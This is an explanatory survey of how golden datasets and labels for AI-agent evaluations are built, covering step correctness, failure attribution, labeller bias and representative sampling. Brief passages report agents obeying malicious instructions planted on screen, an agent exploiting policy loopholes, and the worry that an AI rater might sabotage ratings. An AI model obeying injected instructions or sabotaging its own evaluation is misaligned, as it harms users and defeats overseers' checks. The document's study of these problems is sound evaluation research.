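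On balance, a plain fail seems like the wrong label. Anthropic's own test of a good task is whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and two airline managers could easily disagree about this one. The case resembles the spare lid in the previous section, where the policy had a gap that someone in charge needed to close. When Anthropic stated in the policy that the aim was to prevent any route to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. This suggests it had been following the text as written rather than ignoring a rule it understood. The airline might still prefer an agent that asks a supervisor before using such a gap, and it could write that into the policy too.

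An outcome label can't distinguish this agent from one that broke the policy by changing the flights, since both fail. A rubric could distinguish them if it had separate criteria for the customer's result, the policy's wording and the policy's purpose.

Doubtful labels can also hide differences between models. Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 first scored almost the same on the airline tasks, at 70.1% and 70.0%. After Anthropic corrected several faults in the tasks, including how they handled loopholes, the scores rose to 87.8% and 77.4%. Anthropic doesn't report how much of the change came from the loopholes. It was also correcting a test of its own products, though it submitted the fixes to the benchmark's creators.

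### What makes a step correct

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these step-labelled sets and covers agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Its 305 tasks are divided into 2,814 subgoals, which the agent must reach in order. For every step, an annotator recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. Annotators spent over 5,000 hours producing 67,264 labels, or roughly four and a half minutes per label. Each task took an annotator five to 20 hours.

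A reviewer labelled each task before seeing the annotator's work. The reviewer and annotator agreed with a kappa of 0.99 on which subgoal the step targeted, 0.94 on completion, 0.87 on progress and 0.85 on feasibility. Progress and feasibility are harder to judge. A code edit may add a feature but also introduce a bug, and an option may seem not to exist until somebody opens the right submenu. The team left out tasks whose subgoals could be done in any order, which probably made the labelling easier.

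Labels this detailed distinguish attempts that would get the same outcome label. An agent that fails at the first subgoal and one that fails at the ninth both score zero on the outcome. In some attempts, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but took more than 50 steps that served none of them.

*CUARewardBench* defines a correct step by its effect on the chance of success:

P(success after the step) > P(success before the step)

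A step is incorrect if it lowers the agent's chance of success, and redundant if it leaves that chance unchanged. An agent with an 80% chance of success might make a mistake that lowers it to 50% and still succeed. An attempt can also fail when every step is sound, for example because the payment service is down. The set therefore includes bad steps from successful attempts and good steps from failed ones.

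Under the benchmark's own definition, correct steps make success more likely, so step correctness and success should be correlated, and the benchmark's description of them as "orthogonal" is too strong. The definition also doesn't specify which agent finishes the task after a given step. This matters because a strong agent may recover easily from a mistake that would ruin a weaker agent's attempt.

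People have to estimate these probabilities, so *CUARewardBench* labels only key steps, which are either good moves that were not obvious or bad moves that looked reasonable. It has labels for 346 key steps (182 good and 164 bad) and for whether each of 272 attempts succeeded. It largely leaves out redundant steps because annotators found them hard to identify reliably.

In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) label whether an agent's action is aligned with what the user wants. An aligned action serves the user's instruction rather than someone else's, causes no unauthorised or unwanted consequences, and can reasonably be read as contributing to the task. It need not be efficient or even successful. Their dataset, MisActBench, contains 2,264 labelled actions from 558 trajectories, and 1,000 of those actions are misaligned. In 562 of the misaligned actions, the agent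 obeyed malicious instructions planted on a web page or elsewhere on the screen. Another 210 caused harm by accident, and the other 228 were irrelevant to the task.

Three people labelled each action independently, and their agreement was high (Fleiss' kappa of 0.84). Two choices about the data probably helped. An annotator had already removed uninformative steps, such as clicks on empty space. Ning and colleagues also used only attacks that had worked, and inserted many of the accidental deviations into otherwise normal trajectories, so the misaligned actions may stand out more than they would in ordinary use.

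These definitions can give the same step different labels. Suppose the shop's agent searches the help pages for a recall of the kettle and finds nothing. Ning and colleagues would label the search aligned because it was a genuine attempt to help. An *OSWorld-Pro* annotator would probably record no progress, and *CUARewardBench* would treat the search as redundant and leave it out. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) sensibly treats searching again with different keywords as normal exploration, but counts repeating a search that has already failed as an error from the second time onwards.

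### The first decisive error

When an attempt fails, a team usually wants to know which mistake to fix. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a dataset called Who&When for this purpose. It has 184 failed attempts from 127 systems in which several agents work together, and each label names the agent and the step responsible. Let Z(τ) be 1 if trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if

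Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

where τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ is the same trajectory with that mistake put right. Earlier steps stay as they were, and later ones change so that they are correct too. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the label.

Taken literally, this formula always selects the first mistake, even if the agent later corrected it, because the imagined trajectory contains no further mistakes. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) avoids this by telling annotators to skip mistakes that the agent later corrects or that never affect the result.

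Responsibility is harder to assign when another part of the system should have caught the mistake. Suppose the shop adds a component that checks refunds before they go out. At step 3 the agent misreads the order and proposes a $47 refund, at step 4 the checker approves it, and at step 5 the shop pays it. The Who&When rule places the decisive error at step 3. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would place it at step 4, where failure becomes inevitable, because the system could still have recovered until the checker approved the refund. Both labels are defensible, but they would lead the shop to repair different components. A team has to choose one rule before labelling starts, and scores from datasets with different rules are not comparable.

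Attributing failures is slow and uncertain. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent 84 hours on it, or nearly half an hour per case, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They discussed the doubtful ones until they agreed. Part of the difficulty was that the logs recorded each agent's outputs but not its inputs. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the cases can't be reliably attributed from such logs. They also recorded the inputs for their own 220 failures. Even so, agreement between annotators before discussion, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the responsible component and only 0.64 for the step.

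*CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports better agreement on CUAErrorBench, its dataset of 204 failed attempts at desktop tasks. Annotators start from the final failure and work back to the earliest step that introduced a new cause, then record the type of error, the evidence, a correction and their confidence. Before discussion, two annotators chose exactly the same step in 85.8% of cases. The instructions describe them as verifying a diagnosis proposed by a program, which could have drawn both towards the same answer. But the programs tested matched the final step label in fewer than half of cases, so the annotators can't simply have approved suggestions.

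*CUADebug* also tested whether its labels were useful by restarting 144 failed attempts just before the labelled step. The agent completed 13.9% of the tasks with no diagnosis and 31.9% with the human diagnosis and correction. The labels helped, but about two-thirds of the attempts still failed, so the label is better understood as the first thing to fix than as the sole cause of the failure.

Some datasets now label more than one step per failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* marks every step that contributed to the failure. *Fine-MFA* (2026) has annotators mark the stretch of steps where the error arose, the type of error, the evidence for it and how it spread to later steps.

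### Coarse and fine labels

Many datasets also classify the type of mistake. An early example is MAST, a list of 14 failure modes that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It groups them into faulty system design, poor coordination between agents and inadequate checking of results, as *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) explains. Its dataset has more than 1,600 annotated trajectories from seven agent frameworks, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). The team used a language model to label at that scale, so most of the set is silver. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that the model's labels matched experts' labels with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77.

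People labelled all 148 long trajectories in *TRAIL* (2025), which come from software engineering and information retrieval. *AgentCompass* (2025) counts 1,987 logged operations in the set, of which 575 contain at least one error. The best model tested in 2025 scored 11% at finding and classifying the errors. But *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) found that annotators attached related errors sometimes to a tool's operation and sometimes to the model's, and that some of their explanations contradicted the text they had marked. A model could therefore lose marks for a sensible answer, so the 11% probably understates the best model's ability.

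*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of coarse and fine labels. It contains 1,000 synthetic trajectories for testing whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour by agents. Each trajectory is labelled safe or unsafe, and the unsafe ones also have three fine labels: where the risk came from (8 options), how the agent failed (14) and what harm resulted (10). A generator selected these labels first and then produced a trajectory to fit them. After automatic filtering, five reviewers audited the whole set. Two checked each trajectory independently, and a third settled disagreements.

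| Label | Labels reviewed | Changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Source of risk | 497 | 64 | 12.9% |
| Type of failure | 497 | 67 | 13.5% |
| Resulting harm | 497 | 34 | 6.8% |

The reviewers changed five verdicts and 165 fine-grained labels. Of the 497 unsafe trajectories, 129 (26%) needed at least one fine-grained label corrected. Verdicts needed fewer changes partly because the generator wrote deliberately different safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario, and real attempts would include more borderline cases.

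Even after the audit, the fine-grained labels may be less settled than they appear from these figures. Three graduate students labelled 50 of the unsafe trajectories from scratch. They agreed with the final labels 84.7% of the time on the source of risk and on the harm, but only 67.3% of the time on the type of failure. They therefore disagreed with the final failure type about a third of the time, although the reviewers had changed only 13.5% of the original failure-type labels. The sample is small, but the reviewers may have accepted plausible labels too readily, as the reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam did.

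Annotators in CUAErrorBench also agreed more often on the broad category of error (94.6% of cases) than on the subtype (85.8%). Detailed categories also need more data. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed trajectories into 26 detailed types. A random sample of 50 contained every broad category but, on average, only 81% of the detailed types, and even 500 trajectories missed some. If the shop's agent fails 40 of its 200 cases, the team can probably learn which broad problems are common, but it can't conclude that a rare type of failure never happens.

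Detailed labels can still be reliable. *OSWorld-Pro*'s step labels are far more detailed than *ATBench*'s failure types, yet its annotators agreed very well. They answered narrow questions about what was on the screen, whereas *ATBench*'s annotators had to choose one main failure from 14 overlapping types. For example, a refund issued without confirmation is both an unconfirmed action and a departure from procedure, so two careful people could label it differently. The shop would get more reliable labels by asking whether the agent obtained confirmation before the refund, and whether it described the policy correctly, than by asking for the main type of failure.

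## Bias from the people and tools that produce the labels

Bias is error that leans one way across the whole pool of labellers, so adding labellers does not reduce it. A vote can remove one labeller's misreading of an attempt, because a colleague will probably read it correctly, but it confirms the mistake if the whole team has learned the same wrong rule.

Suppose the shop's staff label 100 recorded attempts, and in 20 of them the agent issued a refund without asking the customer to confirm. In one case, the labellers are tired, and each has a 20% chance of mislabelling any attempt, independently of the others. In another, they are careful, but their trainer told them that "I want my money back" already counts as confirmation, so they all pass those 20 attempts and label the other 80 correctly.

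| Labellers per attempt | Wrong labels after a majority vote, tired staff | Wrong labels after a majority vote, mistrained staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 20% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 20% |

Any two tired labellers agree on 68% of attempts, while the mistrained labellers agree on all of them, so the biased set would score higher on agreement. It also raises the agent's pass rate by 20 points. To discover the problem, the team needs a check from outside the pool, such as a labeller trained by someone else or a ruling from the person who wrote the policy.

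### Who the labellers are

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built DICES (2023), a collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, to study how ratings depend on the people who give them. It includes the 350 conversations and 123 raters used in the simulations described earlier. The team recorded each rater's gender, age group and ethnicity, and published every rating instead of a single verdict for each conversation.

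Homan and colleagues (2023) modelled the ratings that 252 people gave to 1,340 conversations. The combination of a rater's ethnicity and gender strongly affected the ratings, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. A pool of raters balanced on ethnicity and gender separately could therefore still produce skewed ratings.

Differences between groups are honest disagreement, but they become bias when only one group's answers are used to represent everyone. Suppose the agent's remark about opening the box annoys 60% of the shop's older customers and 20% of its younger ones, and the shop has equal numbers of each. The remark then annoys 40% of customers overall. If all the labellers are in their twenties, they will put the figure at about 20%, whether there are five of them or 50.

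The usual remedy is to recruit labellers who resemble the customers, or to give more weight to groups that are scarce among the labellers. Both approaches require many people when several traits are combined. Dividing 123 labellers by two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups leaves about four per combination, too few for precise estimates. People who label for pay may also differ from customers of the same age and background.

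Some benchmarks take their labels from people who were not recruited as annotators. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents that keep notes on a user will save a doubtful claim and rely on it in later chats. Half of its base items are personal dilemmas from an online advice forum, and the "ground-truth stance" for each is the top community comment. That comment reflects what the forum's regular voters liked, which may not match what other people think.

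Labels can also reflect the tastes of particular experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. The labels come from ten researchers recruited through one fellowship programme and one research centre. When Baig and colleagues showed models some of these researchers' past preferences, the models' explanations often relied on which techniques a particular researcher favoured. A model could raise its score that way without getting better at judging research.

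### Authors who label their own benchmark

In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, four of the paper's authors labelled a golden subset of 50 of the 1,600 tasks, scoring each on six measures from 1 to 5. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.68, just above the conventional minimum of 0.667. The LLM judge's scores were within one point of theirs on 88% of answers.

The concern is shared assumptions, not dishonesty. The authors defined the fault they were looking for and wrote the scoring guide, and the judge's instructions contain the same definition. For example, an answer that presents the user's claim as an equally valid alternative scores 3 for sycophancy, which is a failure, but some readers would call that answer fair on a personal dilemma. If the definition is too broad, the authors and the judge will make the same error, and their agreement won't reveal it. The one-point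 tolerance is also generous, because a 2 from the judge and a 3 from the authors count as agreement even though 2 is a pass and 3 is a failure.

A better check is to give outsiders the written guide and the same 50 tasks, with no other help. If they agree with the authors much less than the authors agree with one another, the authors are probably relying on something they never wrote down. But outsiders who follow the guide will reproduce any fault in it, so someone also has to ask them whether the definition makes sense.

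### Labellers who see a model's answer first

Support staff might approve a model's draft labels without checking them carefully. *Human-AI Complementarity*, the Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, measured this effect. Its researchers trained a model to search the web, select quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the model's confidence. They recruited crowd workers to check the sentences on which the model was least confident, and showed separate groups different parts of its output.

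On these 280 sentences, the model's verdict was right about 60% of the time, and people working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them the model's evidence, reasoning and verdict made no significant difference to overall accuracy, because the gains and losses cancelled out. When the verdict was right, accuracy rose from 71.3% to as much as 86%. When it was wrong, people did significantly worse than they would have alone.

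Only one of the nine forms of help improved overall accuracy. It showed people the search results and selected quotations, without the reasoning or the verdict, and they were right 73.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model was right and did not fall where it was wrong.

A model's draft labels change which errors remain in a golden set. People working alone make scattered mistakes that a vote can remove, but people who follow a draft all repeat the model's mistakes. If the agent under test uses a similar model, it may make those mistakes too and be scored as correct. Average label accuracy could rise even as this bias gets worse.

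Experiments reviewed by the DeepMind researchers suggest that over-reliance falls when people must decide before they see the AI's advice. The shop could ask staff to record their own verdict before seeing the draft, but that would lose most of the time the draft was supposed to save. A quicker check is to plant some wrong drafts and count how many the staff approve, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

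One test isn't enough, because the effect of assistance changes as labellers improve. In a later round with the same pool of workers, unassisted accuracy across the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and seeing the full output, including the verdict and confidence, made workers less accurate than they were without help.

### Labellers who ask a model themselves

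Even when a team hides its own model's suggestions, labellers can get their answers from another model. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used a language model for a paid summarising task. The study was small, and people choosing labels have less to gain from a model than these workers, who were writing text.

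In follow-up work the same year, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used models. That share fell by about half when they asked workers not to use models and made it harder to copy and paste. However, workers who had been asked not to use a model included less of the essential information in their summaries.

The follow-up also found that summaries written with a model were good but resembled one another. In a labelling task, this would look like reliability. If three workers each put an item to the same model, a majority vote counts one opinion three times, and the golden set the team paid for is really a silver one. Both estimates date from 2023. The problem is probably larger now because AI use has spread, and obstacles to copying and pasting are probably less effective because an agent can read the screen.

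A team can check whether labellers are consulting a model by including items that popular models get wrong in a recognisable way. A labeller who repeatedly gives a model's particular wrong answer has probably consulted it. But such items become scarce as models improve, and people sometimes make the same mistakes unaided, as when Gurram's labellers believed plausible reports of tool calls that had never happened. Letting labellers use AI openly and recording what they ask may work better, so the team at least knows which labels are independent.

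### Keeping only the items people agree on

Removing disputed items makes a set easier than the real work and can change which agent scores higher. Suppose two labellers agree on 160 of the shop's 200 cases, and the support lead later decides the labels for the other 40.

| | Agreed cases (160) | Disputed cases (40) | All cases (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 144 right (90%) | 20 right (50%) | 164 right (82%) |
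| Agent B | 140 right (87.5%) | 30 right (75%) | 170 right (85%) |

A shop that had discarded the disputed cases would choose agent A, which is worse on the work as a whole.

*Regularization Through Reasoning* used its golden set of 500 conversations, on which both experts had agreed, to compare ways of combining quality scores from three language models. A plain average came closest to the experts. The paper then used that average to label 15,000 conversations from each of six other datasets, without filtering them for agreement. The average may well work there too, but the paper had tested it against the experts only on conversations that they found clear.

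Zhai and colleagues took the gentler approach of keeping disputed items and marking them. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026), a design for testing judgements about research, requires at least three experts per item. It tags an item as ambiguous if agreement is below 60% and leaves it out of the main score. Whether an item is left out can depend on how the team calculates agreement. If two of three experts choose the same option, the majority's share is 67% and the item counts towards the main score. But only one of the three possible pairs of experts agrees, so if the team measures agreement by pairs, it is 33% and the item is left out.

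In *TASTE*, four researchers scored each of 135 proposals, discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences with those of the pair who had taken no part in that discussion. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, which was 53% before and 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only for judgements that researchers marked as strongly confident, from 59% to 68%, and keeping only those would leave 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion.

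The benchmark keeps a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference becomes the label. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with it 77% of the time. This is better than keeping only unanimous items, because other researchers can still disagree with the label and the team can report how often they do. The estimate may be slightly too high, since the team tested its filters on the same ratings. The benchmark also can't measure how a model handles the many proposals researchers were unsure about.

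### When labellers are no better than the agent

The remedies so far all depend on better-organised people producing labels good enough to judge the agent, which they can't do once the agent is as accurate as they are. Suppose labels with two options are right 80% of the time, and the agent's errors are unrelated to the labellers'. A perfect agent then scores 80%. An agent that is right 88% of the time scores 0.88 × 0.80 + 0.12 × 0.20 = 72.8%, so it seems less accurate than the labellers. But an agent that copies every mistake the labellers make scores 100%, although it is right only 80% of the time.

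On DeepMind's full set of 1,918 sentences, the AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with an average of 75.1% for a single crowd worker and 80.6% for a majority vote of crowd workers. If the researchers had used the crowd's labels as the standard, they would have counted many of the AI's correct verdicts as errors. They could measure the difference only because trained fact-checkers had already labelled the sentences. Whether human labels are accurate enough to judge a system can therefore depend on who produced them.

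The researchers then combined the AI with the crowd, accepting the AI's verdict when more than 62% of its runs agreed and using the crowd's majority vote for the remaining 280 sentences. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the crowd 71.3%. Accuracy on the whole set rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the crowd could also see the AI's evidence. Some of that two-point gain may come from practice, because the assisted ratings came later and from the same pool of workers. In the final round, combining the AI with unassisted workers gave 90.3% accuracy.

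This method works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy and people don't fail on the same items. It also leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. Based on the published percentages, the AI made about 236 errors, roughly 125 of them on sentences that no person in the combined system looked at. A team using this method should also have people check a random sample of the AI's confident verdicts.

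Judging research proposals is harder for everyone, and experts still do it better than models. The best model on *TASTE*, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for researchers. The standard 95% intervals are about 50% to 70% for the model and 68% to 86% for the researchers, but the real uncertainty is larger because the pairs reuse only 50 proposals. None of the other models tested was clearly better than chance.

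Part of the gap arose because the models often judged proposals by how well they answered their prompts. The guide told researchers not to focus on this, and the models saw the same guide. The problem occurred mainly when both proposals answered the same prompt. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different prompts. If the overall figure is the same kind of average, Fable 5 was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs, which shared a prompt. Hiding the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

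In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements with each other while the models answered alone. One of the benchmark's creators replied that a capable reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a simulated discussion, but accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which seems too little for a considered opinion. The 77% therefore measures quick expert judgement, and experts who took more time might agree more often.

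### Should human labels stay the standard?

The DeepMind researchers give three reasons for keeping people involved even if AI raters become more accurate overall. People may still do better on particular problems, or be harder to fool. Human values change, and people are by definition the authority on their own preferences. An advanced AI rater might also sabotage the ratings, and society has much more experience guarding against dishonest people. Baig and colleagues add the practical reason that some safety research has no measurable result to check against.

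People also still outperform models on much ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

One argument against using human labels as the standard is that they penalise an agent for being right when people are wrong, and the penalty grows as agents improve. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to choose better questions. If the published designs were the answer key, a model would lose marks for improving on them. The scholar's judgement would still be a useful standard for the choice of questions.

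The argument from preferences is the strongest of DeepMind's three, but it covers only labels that record what people want. Customers decide whether a message felt rude, but their opinion doesn't determine whether a sentence about history is accurate, and the AI rater has already outperformed crowd raters on that sort of question. Concern about sabotage is a good reason for people to be able to check an AI rater, but it doesn't make their unaided verdicts correct. Human labels should probably remain the standard for preferences and for decisions that somebody has the authority to make. For facts, a team should use them only where nothing better is available.

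### Measured outcomes, proofs and assisted verdicts

A benchmark can score answers by **measured outcomes** instead of people's opinions about what will work. *TasteVal* (2026) does this for the design of machine learning experiments. Models and human experts plan the experiments, the same coding model carries them out within the same limits on time and computing power, and the results determine the score. The 24 experts had research experience in the area of their task and were paid for 4 to 16 hours of background reading. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline, which the best model now beats.

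In *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues attribute 23% of the researchers' disagreements to different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise, which an experiment could test. They attribute another 21% to weighing importance, novelty and tractability differently, and no experiment could settle how much novelty should count.

When the real outcome is slow or hard to observe, teams use a substitute, which can introduce its own bias. *TastyBench* (2025) ranks papers by how fast they gain citations, which it says favours practical improvements to algorithms and efficiency that many other researchers can use. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives models the literature up to 2025 and scores their proposals by how closely they match what the same research communities published in 2026, so an excellent idea that nobody pursued would score badly. The shop could use repeat complaints and disputed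 charges as a substitute, but an agent that refunds everybody would score very well.

**Machine-checked proofs** don't need a labeller to decide whether an argument is correct. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step, so neither the author's fame nor the plausibility of the text can influence the verdict. This works for mathematics and for software properties that can be stated formally. The shop could prove that its refund tool never pays out more than the price of the order, but not that a crack in a lid counts as damage. A person also has to confirm that the formal statement means what the team intended, because the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

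**Human verdicts with AI help** suit the widest range of claims, including those that people can judge once they have the right evidence. For a long attempt by the shop's agent, a model could find the order record, the relevant policy clause and the message in which the customer confirmed, and leave the verdict to the labeller. The same kind of help worked for DeepMind's less practised raters. But the labeller depends on what the model selects. If the model overlooks the clause that forbids the refund, the labeller may never learn that the clause exists, so the team needs people to label some attempts from the full record.

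## What it means for the set to be representative

A golden set gives a misleading score when its items don't resemble the work the score is supposed to describe, even if every label is correct. A team that calls its set representative has to say what it represents, and there are at least four reasonable answers.

A golden dataset can represent current traffic, meaning the requests that users send now. It can also represent the intended range of use, which includes requests the agent should handle but rarely gets, such as those in a language the company has just begun to support. Some public benchmarks aim to represent economically important work, so they choose tasks by wages or output. A set can also concentrate on cases where failure has serious consequences, however rare. A set built for one of these purposes is usually a poor guide to the others.

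### Population, strata and weights

In survey statistics, the population is every case the team wants its score to apply to, and the sampling frame is the list the team draws from. Suppose a travel company tests how well its agent handles customer requests, using items from three months of chat logs. The logs leave out people who telephoned, people who gave up before typing anything and people who refused to let the company keep their messages, so even a random sample of the logs can't represent them.

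Strata are the groups the team divides the population into before sampling. A stratum's weight is how much it counts towards the final score. The travel company's golden set contains the same number of examples from each of its three strata.

| Request | Share of traffic | Share of the set | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 60% | one third | 90% |
| Booking change | 35% | one third | 80% |
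| Account deletion | 5% | one third | 40% |

The plain average of the three success rates is 70%. For the traffic-weighted average, the team multiplies each rate by that stratum's share of traffic and adds the results:

0.60 × 90% + 0.35 × 80% + 0.05 × 40% = 84%

The 84% is the right number for predicting the agent's workload. Staff should expect to step in on about 1,600 of the next 10,000 requests if the mix of requests stays the same. The 70% treats the three services as equally important. It would suit a supplier that sells the agent to many companies and doesn't know their traffic, but it doesn't predict the success rate at any one company unless that company's requests are split equally among the three services.

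The decision to let the agent delete accounts should depend on its 40% success rate on deletions, not on either average. The traffic-weighted average can hide poor performance on deletions. If a new version succeeded on 92% of refunds and 82% of booking changes but only 10% of deletions, its traffic-weighted score would rise slightly, to 84.4%, while its plain average would fall to 61.3%.

If the company can estimate what failures cost, it can weight by cost as well. For example, a failed refund might cost $5 in staff time, a failed booking change $20, and a failed deletion, which may erase the wrong person's travel credit, $500. In every 1,000 requests, the agent fails 60 refunds ($300), 70 booking changes ($1,400) and 30 deletions ($15,000). Deletions therefore account for about 90% of the cost of failures, although they make up only 5% of the traffic.

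A sample in proportion to traffic is a poor way to study them. Out of 200 items, only about ten will be deletions (5% of 200), and luck alone could make it five or 15. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%. Rudd and colleagues give the usual formula for the number of items a team needs:

n = z² × m(1 − m) / ε²

Here m is the expected success rate, ε is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To measure each success rate to within ten percentage points, the travel company needs 35 refunds, 62 booking changes and 93 deletions, or 190 items in all. A proportional sample would need about 1,860 items to include 93 deletions. Oversampling deletions and correcting with weights takes far less labelling, although the traffic-weighted average becomes somewhat less precise.

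### How three benchmarks chose their items

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) set out to represent economically important work. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay, keeping only those done mainly on a computer. An occupation qualified if a language model classified at least 60% of its tasks in O\*NET, the US government's database of jobs, as digital. That left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. Experts in the same occupation then rated how representative the tasks were, giving them an average of 4.4 out of 5.

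The choice of occupations reflects the economy, but the overall score gives every occupation equal weight because each has the same number of tasks, whatever its total pay. The score therefore resembles the travel company's plain average. The public part of the set has only five tasks per occupation, and these involve only 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted.

GDPval also leaves out work that depends on proprietary software, personal data or talking to other people, and its prompts supply the full context. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. Many real requests are probably closer to these shortened prompts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 other occupations, with more source files and longer expected working times. These tasks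 broaden coverage, but they aren't a GDP-weighted sample either.

*HealthBench*, which OpenAI published in 2025, is closer to the intended range of use. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, with grading criteria written by 262 physicians who between them had practised in 60 countries. Most of the conversations are synthetic, and OpenAI selected them partly for difficulty, so the physicians' range of experience doesn't guarantee that the questions match what patients in those countries ask. Nearly a tenth of the conversations test whether a model recognises an emergency. Emergencies are presumably far rarer in everyday use, but the larger share makes sense for a set that has to cover serious failures.

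The 100 tasks in *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) come from a log of 10,456,576 requests to personal AI assistants. The users had agreed to share their requests for research.

1. Software grouped similar requests into clusters.
2. A language model read 100 requests from each of the 250 largest clusters, judged 233 of the clusters coherent and wrote a typical scenario for each.
3. Developers built a realistic workspace around a scenario, with emails, spreadsheets and receipts, and two people accepted or rejected it.
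4. The developer wrote the full task, an automated review considered its difficulty and fairness, and two senior reviewers both had to accept it.

The tasks therefore follow patterns in real requests, but they aren't a random sample of them. Requests outside the 250 largest clusters could not be selected. The pass rate also counts all 100 tasks equally, so a very common kind of request has no more influence than a less common one. People who agree to share their messages may also ask for different things from people who refuse, which would bias the log.

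The developers also added complications to most tasks, such as outdated records, similar-looking accounts or malicious instructions, as Koc (2026) explains in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*. In 77 tasks, three-quarters of the set, the agent has to name files it used or the record that settled a conflict. Everyday requests are unlikely to ask for this so often, and the requirement affects the scores. In one task, the agent chooses a restaurant for a group dinner. It picked the right one in 828 of 846 attempts but passed only 220, and 518 attempts failed solely because the answer didn't name the required sources.

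Koc told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, that the team wanted a "good distribution of tasks that gave us good signals" about the models. A good distribution and good signals conflict to some extent. A request that every model handles easily doesn't help distinguish between them, but it belongs in a sample of traffic if users send it often. The best model's pass rate of 62.5% is therefore a fair result for these 100 tasks, but it is probably lower than the model's success rate on the requests the tasks were based on.

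ShellBench does test extensively for serious failures. Of its 721 grading criteria, 381 concern safety, such as whether the agent withholds private information when it replies to an email. Among attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% failed at least one safety criterion. But the criteria have no severity ratings, so these results can't be used to calculate an expected cost like the travel company's.

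### Benchmarks compared with real work

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market. A language model matched a sample of the tasks to job categories and skills in O\*NET, and two people checked 90 of the matches, with agreement of about 90%.

Computer and mathematical work dominates the benchmarks but accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Management makes up 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work 0.3%, although most work in both fields is digital. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to convenience, since benchmark builders favour tasks with clear instructions and results that software can check. That seems right, and would also explain why benchmarks neglect working with other people, which is part of almost every job.

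The exact percentages are less reliable, because they describe a reduced sample and would change if every task were counted. To save money, Wang and colleagues stopped sampling a benchmark once new tasks rarely added new categories. For example, they sampled only 300 tasks from a benchmark of 16,833 office tasks.

Wang and colleagues also measure coverage, the share of categories with at least one task. The 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of the job categories and 85.4% of the skills. Coverage is useful for finding gaps, but one task is enough to cover a category, so a set can have full coverage and still be badly out of proportion. A task can also belong to the right category without representing the job. In 27% of the benchmark examples the agent needs only one skill, whereas real assignments usually combine several.

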